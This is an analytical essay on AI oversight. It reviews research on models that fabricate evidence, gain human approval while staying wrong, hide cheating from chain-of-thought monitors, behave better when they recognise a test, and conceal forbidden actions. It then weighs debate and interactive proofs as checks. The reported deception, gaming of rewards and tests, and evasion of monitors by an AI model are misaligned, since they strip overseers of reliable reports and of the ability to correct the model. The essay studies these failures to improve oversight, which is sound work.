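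The models hardly became more accurate, although people approved of their work more often. After the first kind of reading training, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on a two-option question, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Fabricated evidence contributed to this, though Wen and colleagues do not say how much. The models also invented evidence before training, but it was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer, and after training it was more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about funding for scientific journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. The trained model also selectively quoted real fragments of the passage, which is harder to catch because an evaluator who looks up the quotation will find it.

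The change in consistency is the result most relevant to the hope that lies are harder to keep consistent than truths. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. In one example it began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The training did not reward consistency directly, but raters tend to reject arguments that contradict themselves, so a model that learns from their approval will learn to avoid contradictions, whether or not its answers improve. Raters who look for inconsistencies during training can therefore remove the flaws that overseers look for later.

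Similarly, faulty programs from the trained model could still pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on testing. In one pair of faulty programs, the untrained model's version passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests and often failed the evaluator's first one. The trained model's version passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set, but it passed every test the evaluator tried. The evaluators ran their tests independently and the results were genuine, but they were still misleading, as the accurate damage reports from German radar stations had been.

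Carelessness does not explain the result, because evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the training signal, between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more errors when judging the trained model's output. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect signal probably caused the result.

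The experiment used small models that are now well out of date, and it set strict time limits. The evaluators would surely have accepted fewer wrong answers if they had had an afternoon for each question. They also had no AI help, such as a second AI arguing the other side. But more capable models should be better at inventing support, and people who review AI work in large volumes may have less than three minutes for each item.

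Datasets and scientific papers with invented results would probably be harder to judge than the reading task. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage and could in principle have found every invented quotation. Someone reading a data file has no original to check it against unless the laboratory kept one. Numbers that vary too little may expose a careless fabricator but not a careful one. An AI reviewer that reads only the file has the same problem.

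### Written reasoning as a controlled channel

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it can show an overseer what a model leaves out of its answer. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reported that an AI monitor could catch o3-mini cheating on programming tasks far better when it read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini.

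But the AI writes these notes, so it controls them too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) gives an example that involves no wrongdoing. Researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether one film came out later than another, and separately asked the same question with the films swapped. It answered yes both times and wrote reasoning to support each answer. Anyone who saw only one of the explanations would have found nothing wrong with it. The researchers found the contradiction by comparing the two answers. The share of answers that models apparently justified after the fact ranged from 13 per cent for the worst model tested to 0.04 per cent for the best.

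In a different test, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Inference-Time-Compute*, added a cue to a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the influence. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, acknowledged it in 59 per cent of these cases, compared with 7 per cent for a similar model without that training.

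Training can make the omissions worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

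These percentages measure different things. If the 26 per cent rise reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had gone up.

Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view, and mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty the most likely cause. The affected run was small and was not used for any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but any overseer who punishes an AI for admitting to something will get fewer admissions.

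OpenAI's 2025 paper found that, under light training pressure, rewarding agents for reasoning that satisfied a monitor could make them more capable and better behaved. Google's run shows why developers should be wary of such rewards. Cheng adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and that nobody knew how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could do this when Google released it, because the test for it did not yet exist.

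Evidence from newer models is mixed on whether people can still detect deception by reading a model's reasoning. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes tests in which a model could continue an attempt to compromise research. The final version of Claude Mythos Preview continued in 7 per cent of cases, down from 12 per cent for an earlier version but above the 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In the cases where the models continued, what they told the user conflicted with their reasoning 65 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview and 5 per cent for Opus 4.6. That is a large increase in covert behaviour, but people could measure it only because the models were more candid in their reasoning than in their output.

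In at least one other case, the model's reasoning showed no sign of fabrication. In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov discusses an incident in which the model's work falsely stated that it had followed a rule. Researchers discovered the problem from the model's internal activity. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forkast, Astra became easier to monitor from its actions alone, even as its reasoning became less transparent. This is somewhat reassuring, since an action such as sending 400 requests to a server leaves traces outside the model's control.

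### Models that recognise fabricated tests

People also fabricate evidence for AI systems to read. To test how a model behaves when it could cause harm, researchers invent companies, emails and files. The test works only if the model treats these as real, but current models often detect that they are invented.

Anthropic had an AI investigator study its models' internal processing during invented scenarios of this kind, and scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored this high, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found awareness of being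 tested in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length.

A model that notices it is being tested can behave better than usual during the test. peralice added a line to the start of a tempting task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Because peralice told the models that the task was a test, the experiment measures how they respond to being told, not how well they recognise a test on their own. The result still makes it harder to interpret a report, covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Some of the improvement is probably real, but a model that recognises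 tests and behaves better during them would produce the same figures.

If models can spot scenarios that people invented, an AI assistant might also spot fabricated evidence that people miss. But the figures for test awareness lack a false-alarm rate, so they don't show how well models distinguish invented scenarios from genuine ones. If a model treated 43 per cent of invented scenarios and 4 per cent of genuine ones as tests, its suspicion would have a likelihood ratio of about 11. With a false-alarm rate of 36 per cent, the ratio would be 1.2, about the same as for untrained people judging lies. Models spend much of their training on artificial tasks, so many could easily lean towards suspecting a test.

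The clues that give away a test may not help a model detect another model's fabrications either. A company invented by a researcher might have too few employees or a conveniently tempting file. The agent in the refusal test, by contrast, has genuine logs to copy and can match their format exactly. A model might be good at recognising the habits of human test-writers but have no special ability to recognise another model's inventions, least of all those of a copy of itself.

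An assistant that noticed a log looked staged would also have to say so for the overseer to benefit. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being tested.

One advantage of AI reviewers is that they can read everything. The grader in peralice's benchmark was right when a person skimming the transcripts was inclined to overrule it, and GPT-4o caught a stronger model cheating because it had access to that model's reasoning. An assistant that compares every description with the code it describes could have caught Fable 5.2's false accounts without any instinct for spotting deception. This works when there is something real to compare the description with.

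### Deliberate deception and careless invention

It is often hard to establish whether a fabrication was deliberate, and some researchers avoid the question. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts a signal as deceptive if it leads someone to a false belief and to an action that benefits the system, whatever the system intended. It separates this from hallucination, in which a model produces false material but gains nothing from the reader's response. By that standard, o3's invented vote was deceptive, since it would have kept o3 in charge, while the invented email addresses were hallucinations, since they defeated the purpose of the emails.

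In some cases, a model's written reasoning shows knowledge of the fabrication at the time. In 2024, OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not open web addresses, but it went ahead with the request without telling the user, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving*. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to work through a piece of code exactly as written, which it could not do. They interpret some of its reasoning as an intention to deceive about having done so. The Gemini 3 agent that discussed its own concealment is an even clearer example.

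Tekofsky found no such statement in the AI Village, where false claims that suited the agent were much more common than any sign of a plan to lie. One of o3's habits suggests how an agent can fabricate evidence and later treat it as genuine. When o3 lacked a piece of information, it made up a plausible placeholder, such as an account name and password, and wrote it in its memory file. Tekofsky suspects that when the memory was later shortened, the note that the item was invented dropped out. If so, nothing in o3's files would then mark the item as false, and o3 could defend it to an overseer without any of the caution that gives human liars away.

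A model may also invent more claims because it makes more claims overall. OpenAI reported that o3 made more claims than its predecessor, o1, and so made both more accurate claims and more invented ones.

Experiments that change what a model believes can separate these explanations better than the model's own account of its reasons. *Why do models task game* studied models that go through the motions of a task to earn credit without really doing it. How often DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. If the model were merely careless, its beliefs about oversight should make no difference. But the same study also found a model that convinced itself it had succeeded, so calculation and self-deception can both play a part.

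An unclear instruction can also make honest behaviour look like cheating. In a test of its chess ability, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never mentioned it in its final answer. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, and Astra did not use the program in any of five further attempts. With only five attempts, a model that still used the program 45 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of never using it. The definition may also have hinted that someone was checking. Even so, the change suggests that much of the original behaviour came from a loose reading of the rules, though it does less to explain why Astra never mentioned the program.

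*Why did my model do that* warns against concluding too quickly either that a model is misaligned or that it is only confused. There is evidence of both kinds of fabrication. Careless, self-serving invention seems much more common, but deliberate concealment is well documented. Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5 took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, readings of its internal activity indicated that it was aware of overstepping.

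The difference affects which checks will work. A careless agent tends to leave evidence that contradicts its fabrication, as Opus 4.1 did when it left the charity's refusal in its memory. A model that adjusts its behaviour to its beliefs about oversight may behave well whenever it expects a check, and might also remove the contradicting evidence. A surprise check of an independent channel should catch both kinds, but a routine check that the AI has learned to expect may catch only the careless kind.

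### The fabrications that nobody caught

The people who found these cases had unusual access. Tekofsky could read the agents' memories and their incoming mail, peralice had the code and a working grader, and Anthropic could examine its model's internal activity. Most users see only the finished answer. If a charity believed an email about Heifer's endorsement, that fabrication would not appear in a list of detected cases.

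Published rates of concealment can also include only the cases that somebody recognised. *Section 4a*, from the same summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that earlier versions took forbidden actions and then tried to hide them in fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions, or one in 100,000. At a rate of one in 100,000, a service handling ten million interactions a day would have 100 such cases daily.

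An overseer could estimate how many fabrications reviewers miss by planting known ones among real reports. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted fabrications and found 12 unplanted ones, the AI might have produced about 20, of which 8 got through. This estimate assumes that the AI's own fabrications are as easy to catch as the planted ones, which may be badly wrong. Wen and colleagues found that a detector reading a model's internal activity scored almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead on their own.

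## Experiments with human judges of AI debate and advice

Wen and colleagues' models misled people who had nobody to tell them that a quotation was invented. In a debate, an opponent would have had a reason to look for fabrications. Researchers have tested debate with human judges, and with AI models standing in for them, and the results are fairly encouraging. But in the most successful experiments, the debaters could not forge the most important evidence.

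### The standard design

In a typical experiment, a judge chooses between two answers to a question, one of them right. The advisers have something the judge needs to answer it, usually a text and sometimes a skill. The judge hears either a debate or a single consultant before choosing. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right 50 per cent of the time.

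In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues asked judges hard reading questions about science fiction stories the judges had not read. General knowledge helped little because the stories were invented, and in 91 per cent of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. The 19 participants, most from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The software showed the judge both speeches at once, because the debater defending the wrong answer often took longer to write and the delay would have been a clue.

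*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection but replaced the human debaters with language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. The judges were 21 trained people and, in separate runs, other models.

| Judges and advisers | Correct with debate | Correct with consultancy | Correct with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
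| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | 84 per cent | 74 per cent | not tested |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78 per cent | 80 per cent | not tested |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88 per cent | 78 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Models judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 76 per cent | 54 per cent | 48 per cent |

These models are now far out of date, but the second row is still useful. GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74 per cent of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could recognise its bad lies, whereas an honest consultant could never quite remove their doubts. Human consultants were much better at lying and deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time when they defended the wrong answer. Looking for slips therefore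 worked against GPT-4 in 2023, but less well against skilled liars.

Khan and colleagues found the same trend among models. They had each adviser write up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Model judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the added persuasiveness. This result is the best evidence for debate in either experiment.

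### Quotations that the debaters could not forge

In both experiments, software checked quotations against the story. Michael and colleagues' judges saw copied passages highlighted in yellow and knew these were word for word. Khan and colleagues marked each quotation as verified or unverified and told judges to trust only the verified ones. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

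The debaters could therefore choose what to show from the story but could not change it. They could still mislead by leaving things out. In a debate the opponent could respond by quoting the missing passage, but in a consultancy nobody could. Michael and colleagues found that in 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues put the figure at 74 per cent, and point out that a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none cannot easily tell an honest consultant, who has none to give, from a dishonest one who is hiding it.

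Verified quotations would help in the refusal test only if the debaters had a reliable record to quote, as they had the story in the experiments. Suppose two AI systems debate whether the test took place, and both can read the server's own records. The honest debater could win by quoting the entry that shows no requests that day. If both debaters had only the agent's four files, the same software would mark a quotation from row 217 as verified because the row is in the file, without checking whether the file is accurate.

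Khan and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to removing this protection. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they compared advisers who could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. The judge's accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy when the advisers had no quotations, because lying became easier. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, so adding the advisers' own arguments helped the side that was wrong. They warn that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer "could simply create an alternative narrative in which their answer is correct".

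This comparison probably understates the danger. The advisers were ordinary models that companies had trained to be honest, among other things, and they often conceded when told to defend the wrong answer. A model trained to win would not have this habit. On the other hand, the judge was also a model, and model judges sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with human judges, who were more accurate than model judges in every other condition, so the experiment does not show how far people's accuracy would have fallen.

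### Judges who can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science, with a strong Gemini model as the adviser and models of varying ability as judges. In three of the sets, though, only the advisers could read the article the questions were about, and a tool again checked their quotations.

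Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of question. When the article was hidden from them, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than alone. When nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all, and a judge as capable as the debaters did worse with a debate than without one. Much of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from showing judges text they couldn't otherwise see.

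On the questions with an article, even weak judges did best when they could read it themselves. An overseer of the refusal test who can get the server's records should read them before arranging a debate about them. Debate becomes more attractive when the records run to millions of lines.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. It chose the right answer on 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type of question. But it convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so a convincing case was little evidence that the answer was right. When they added an opponent to argue against the consultant's choice, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

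A more recent experiment, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), helps explain when an opponent is useful. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

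In three of the five combinations of models tested, adding the critic improved the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points on a 100-point scale that penalises accepting everything. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge treated its objections as claims to check. When the judge was OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B, it seems to have relied on the critic instead of checking solutions itself. It worked through the problem in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31 per cent with one.

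The experiment covered only five combinations, and the critic's skill and the judge's habit of checking rose and fell together, so it cannot separate their effects. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit and later rounds added nothing, which suggests that the later rounds could be skipped to save effort. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions.

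The judge could check the critic's objections because the whole problem was visible. In the refusal test, an overseer could similarly check a critic's claim that the answer in row 217 was not really a refusal. But if the critic claimed that the agent never sent request 217, the overseer would have only one AI's word against another's.

### Disputed claims and judges with opinions

Judges of the science fiction questions had no reason to prefer either answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead recruited people who already had views on COVID-19, 34 of them mainstream and 34 sceptical. The study used 121 claims about the disease, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Each judge gave an initial verdict, talked to one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and then gave a final verdict.

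| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 per cent correct | 61.4 → 60.0 per cent correct |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was large for the mainstream group, but small enough to be due to chance for sceptics. When a single adviser contradicted judges, it changed their minds 75 per cent of the time if they had been wrong and 51 per cent of the time if they had been right.

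GPT-4o as a judge was 69.8 per cent accurate after debates, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent when the researchers gave it the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of their human judges and told the debaters about this persona. It rose almost as much, to 77.3 per cent, when the debaters were not told. It is not obvious why pretending to be a particular person should help. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

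The debaters received reference sources and had to cite them. In describing the debates, Rahman and colleagues mention no software that verified quotations, so a debater could perhaps have misquoted a source or invented a finding. But the researchers prompted the debaters only to argue their side. The experiment shows that debate can help people who already hold opinions, at least when both debaters work from genuine research.

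### Finding no contradiction

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how people use a single AI adviser that is usually right. They began with a well-known success from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

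When Recchia and colleagues looked at the conversations again, they found that people who answered factual questions correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who answered wrongly (5.6), and that people who sent none did best. This suggests that many people relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. An earlier version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), attributes the success partly to people knowing things that the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Harder questions would also lead to longer conversations, so the difference in message counts does not prove that cross-examination was useless. There was no such pattern on reading questions.

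They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, with a model they could talk to. The model alone answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly, while people talking to it answered 69 per cent correctly. Other participants, who first read the model's short arguments for both answers, scored 73 per cent. The 2025 version reports that reading these arguments helped when the model was wrong.

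The second experiment came closer to real oversight. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on the same subjects. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that GPT-4 was usually right, then spent about 20 minutes checking each answer online without using other AI. Half of them also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

People with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and people without it 74 per cent. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, so both groups would have done just as well by accepting every answer. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases.

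Their written explanations show how this happened. Many had looked for something that contradicted the answer, failed to find it, and counted the failure as support. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But if 20 minutes of research exposes just one wrong answer in ten and never casts doubt on a right one, a search that turns up nothing should raise the probability that GPT-4 is right only from 75 to 77 per cent.

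An overseer who looks for inconsistencies has the same weakness. These judges could read web pages that GPT-4 could not alter, an advantage that the overseer with four files lacks. Evidence contradicting most of GPT-4's mistakes probably existed, but people without training in law or surgery did not know where to find it. Independent sources are much less useful to people who have to ask the AI they are checking how to search them. In the cases GPT-4 had got wrong, subject experts thought that only 39 per cent of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

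GPT-4 was not trying to deceive anyone in this experiment. A deceiver could choose false claims that take more than 20 minutes to refute, or write research questions that lead away from the refutation.

Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method beat simply hearing from a leading model that chooses its own answer. In the standard design, the AI consultant is wrong half the time, so the judge has good reason to be suspicious. An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time earns more trust, and an overseer who always agrees with it will score 95 per cent without catching any errors. Recchia and colleagues note that their own methods were simple, and that full debates or expert judges might do better.

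FindTheFlaws (Recchia et al., 2025) is a group of five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. It contains long worked answers that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with the specific mistakes. Researchers can use it to measure whether a reviewer finds the actual mistake, which is a stricter test than whether the reviewer guesses that there is one. But these mistakes are in the written reasoning. An expert reading the fabricated refusal-test log would have nothing to annotate, because each line could have come from a real test.

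### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

In the standard design, researchers assign each debater an answer to defend, so a debater defending a wrong answer may believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to separate lying from being wrong. They asked four models to take sides on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, repeated each question five times and reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's position was stable. The models then debated these questions, sometimes for their own position and sometimes against it, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

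All four models won more often when they argued for what they seemed to believe. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. I would not put much weight on that claim as worded, because the judge's own opinions may also have affected which side won.

The judge favoured the same side of a question in 78 to 86 per cent of trials on average, depending on the format, regardless of which models were arguing. If the judge tends to share the debaters' opinions, as models with similar training may well do, sincere debaters would win more often simply because the judge already agreed with them.

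The other main result comes from GPT-5's comparisons of single arguments by the same model. Without knowing which were sincere, GPT-5 rated the insincere ones as clearer, more relevant, and better supported with evidence and examples. An overseer who preferred the better-supported argument would therefore have tended to favour the insincere one. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show how often this would lead to a mistake.

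### The missing experiment

| Experiment | Judge | Could an adviser invent evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Claims, but not quotations |
| Khan and colleagues, main experiment | People and models | Claims, but not verified quotations |
| Khan and colleagues, arguments only | A model | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Models | Claims, but a tool checked quotations from hidden articles |
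| Rahman and colleagues | People and models | Possibly, though advisers had genuine sources to cite |
| Recchia and colleagues | People | It could make false claims, but judges could search the web |
| Carro and colleagues | A model | Yes, but the questions had no right answers |
| Elasky and colleagues | Models | Claims, but the judge could see the whole problem |

None of these experiments trained an AI adviser to win. Michael and colleagues' human debaters competed for places on a leaderboard, and Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive drafts, which is weaker pressure than training. Khan and colleagues mention a 2023 project by Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic that trained debaters with reinforcement learning but used no human judges. Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and tested them on people, but those people could read the passage or run the program.

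The missing experiment would have people judge evidence that a deceiver has invented in full, made consistent, and learned to make convincing. Researchers could build one from the refusal test. In half the cases, an agent would really send the 400 requests. In the other half, it would have no connection to the new model and would have to invent the log, data file, chart and explanation. Training would reward the agent in both cases whenever practice reviewers approved its report, so that honest reports were as polished as fabricated ones. A program would discard any fabrication whose files contradicted each other. Some honest cases would include ordinary accidents, such as crashed and restarted runs, to measure false alarms. New reviewers, paid for accuracy, would then decide whether each test had taken place. One group would have only the files, and a second could also question the agent.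 A third would watch a debate between two AI systems that had read only the files, and a fourth would watch a debate in which both systems could quote verified lines from the server's records.

Reviewers who see only the files should do better than guessing if lies are noticeably harder to keep consistent than truths. If a single author can make everything agree, accuracy should stay near 50 per cent until reviewers see the server's records. About 260 independent judgements in each group would give a 90 per cent chance of distinguishing 60 per cent accuracy from guessing. Detecting 54 per cent, the average for people judging other people's lies, would take about 1,600. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements, so an experiment of this size is feasible. The researchers would also have to train a model to fabricate safety tests and make sure that nobody deployed it.

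## What recursive oversight can check when one AI supplies the evidence

No published experiment has tested human judges against an AI that invents all of its evidence, but mathematicians have studied an idealized version of the problem since the 1980s. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The verifier needs a method that lets an honest prover establish any true claim but gives a dishonest one almost no chance of establishing a false claim, however it lies. Such methods exist for a wide range of claims, and researchers on debate and recursive oversight draw heavily on them.

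### How questions can expose a lie

Take the formula 2x + 3y + xy, and suppose a prover claims to have added up its values for every case in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the true total is 11, but the prover says 12. Anyone can add four numbers, of course. The method is useful when the formula has 100 variables and the total has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. It works like this:

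1. The verifier asks for a formula in x alone, with the two values of y already added together. The true one is 5x + 3. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 must add up to the claimed total, so the prover cannot give it without admitting to 11. The prover gives 6x + 3, which produces 3 + 9 = 12.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 10, and puts it in place of x. The prover's formula gives 63, and the true one would give 53. The prover must now defend 63.
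3. The verifier asks for the formula in y when x is 10. The true one is 20 + 13y. The prover gives 20 + 23y, because its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 63.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 181. The verifier puts x = 10 and y = 7 into the original formula and gets 111, which exposes the lie.

The prover's answers were all consistent with one another. The verifier caught the lie only by going back to the original formula, which the prover could not change.

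Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each random number has at most a 1 in 100 chance of landing where a false formula gives the right value. Over both rounds, the liar escapes at most 2 per cent of the time. For a similar formula with 100 variables and random numbers from a range of a million, the questioning takes 100 rounds and the liar escapes at most 1 time in 10,000. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, explain that a cheating prover has to keep cheating about formulas with fewer and fewer variables, until only a number is left for the verifier to check.

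Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them. In this table, a "reasonable" amount is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

| Class | Questions in the class | What a limited checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can answer them in a reasonable time | No help |
| NP | A "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in a reasonable time | A written proof |
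| PSPACE | A computer can answer them with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes | One prover to question |
| NEXP | A "yes" has a proof, but it may be exponentially long | Two provers who cannot communicate |

PSPACE includes the problem of working out who wins a board game of reasonable length if both sides play perfectly. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and researchers believe it is larger.

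### Two provers and two copies

Babai and colleagues proved the result about two provers. Suppose a proof is far too long for anyone to read, and the verifier asks the first prover what 1,000 of its lines say. Without a second prover, the first could make up each line to fit the questions so far. The verifier therefore picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and puts it to the second prover, who does not know what else the verifier has asked and so has to answer as if from one fixed text.

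If the first prover departs from that text, the verifier has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing. After 10,000 repetitions, the chance of missing a prover who departs from it every time is at most about 1 in 22,000. If both provers stick to the text and the claim is false, the text must contain flaws, which the verifier's questions are designed to find. But if the provers can pass messages during the questioning, they amount to one prover, and the verifier can again check only claims in PSPACE.

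Two copies of the same AI model can serve as the two provers even though they think alike. The theorem holds whatever plan the provers agree on beforehand, and identical training gives them no more than such a plan could. Babai and colleagues note that the provers may even talk between rounds. An overseer who questions two copies should worry less about their similarity than about a shared file, memory or chat channel that they can use during the questioning.

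Separating the copies would still not expose the fabricated refusal test. Two copies that had memorised the agent's invented data file would agree about every row. The method catches provers who stick to one text because every proof of a false mathematical claim has a flaw the verifier can find, but an invented data file need not have one.

### One path down a tree

Irving and colleagues analyse debate in the same terms. A judge working alone can answer questions in P. If Alice can give the judge an argument to check, the judge can answer questions in NP. If Bob can then reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every reply he could make. Each further statement adds another such layer, and a debate of reasonable length lets the judge answer questions in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly.

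The possible statements and replies in a debate form a tree with too many branches for the judge to read. The judge sees a single path through it, which is informative because each debater has chosen the best available move at every turn. Similarly, a novice who cannot judge any single move in a Go game between two experts can still count the score at the end and see who won.

Irving and colleagues tried this with the pixel game mentioned earlier. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4 per cent if the liar could change its story during the game. Committing to one story hurt the liar, but the liar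 also had to choose from real pixels and could not invent any to fit its story.

Suppose Alice defends the claim that the new model passed the refusal test, and Bob says that the test never took place. Alice replies that the log records 400 requests. Bob says that nobody sent request 217. Alice quotes line 217, which gives a sending time of 14:03:22 and a refusal two seconds later. The judge can easily confirm that the log contains that line, but Bob never denied it. The agent's files cannot show whether the new model received a request at 14:03:22.

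A false theorem has no valid proof, so any attempted proof must contain at least one step that fails, and a good opponent can point the judge to it. But a false report about the world need not contain such a step. In the example with the formula, the prover lied about a total that the original formula determined. If the prover had also supplied the formula, it could have chosen one whose values added up to 12.

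A tree of questions is therefore only as sound as the evidence at its *leaves*, the questions that a person answers directly instead of splitting further. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that debate works only if the material the debaters reveal "cannot be a lie". Verified quotations met that condition in the experiments with human judges.

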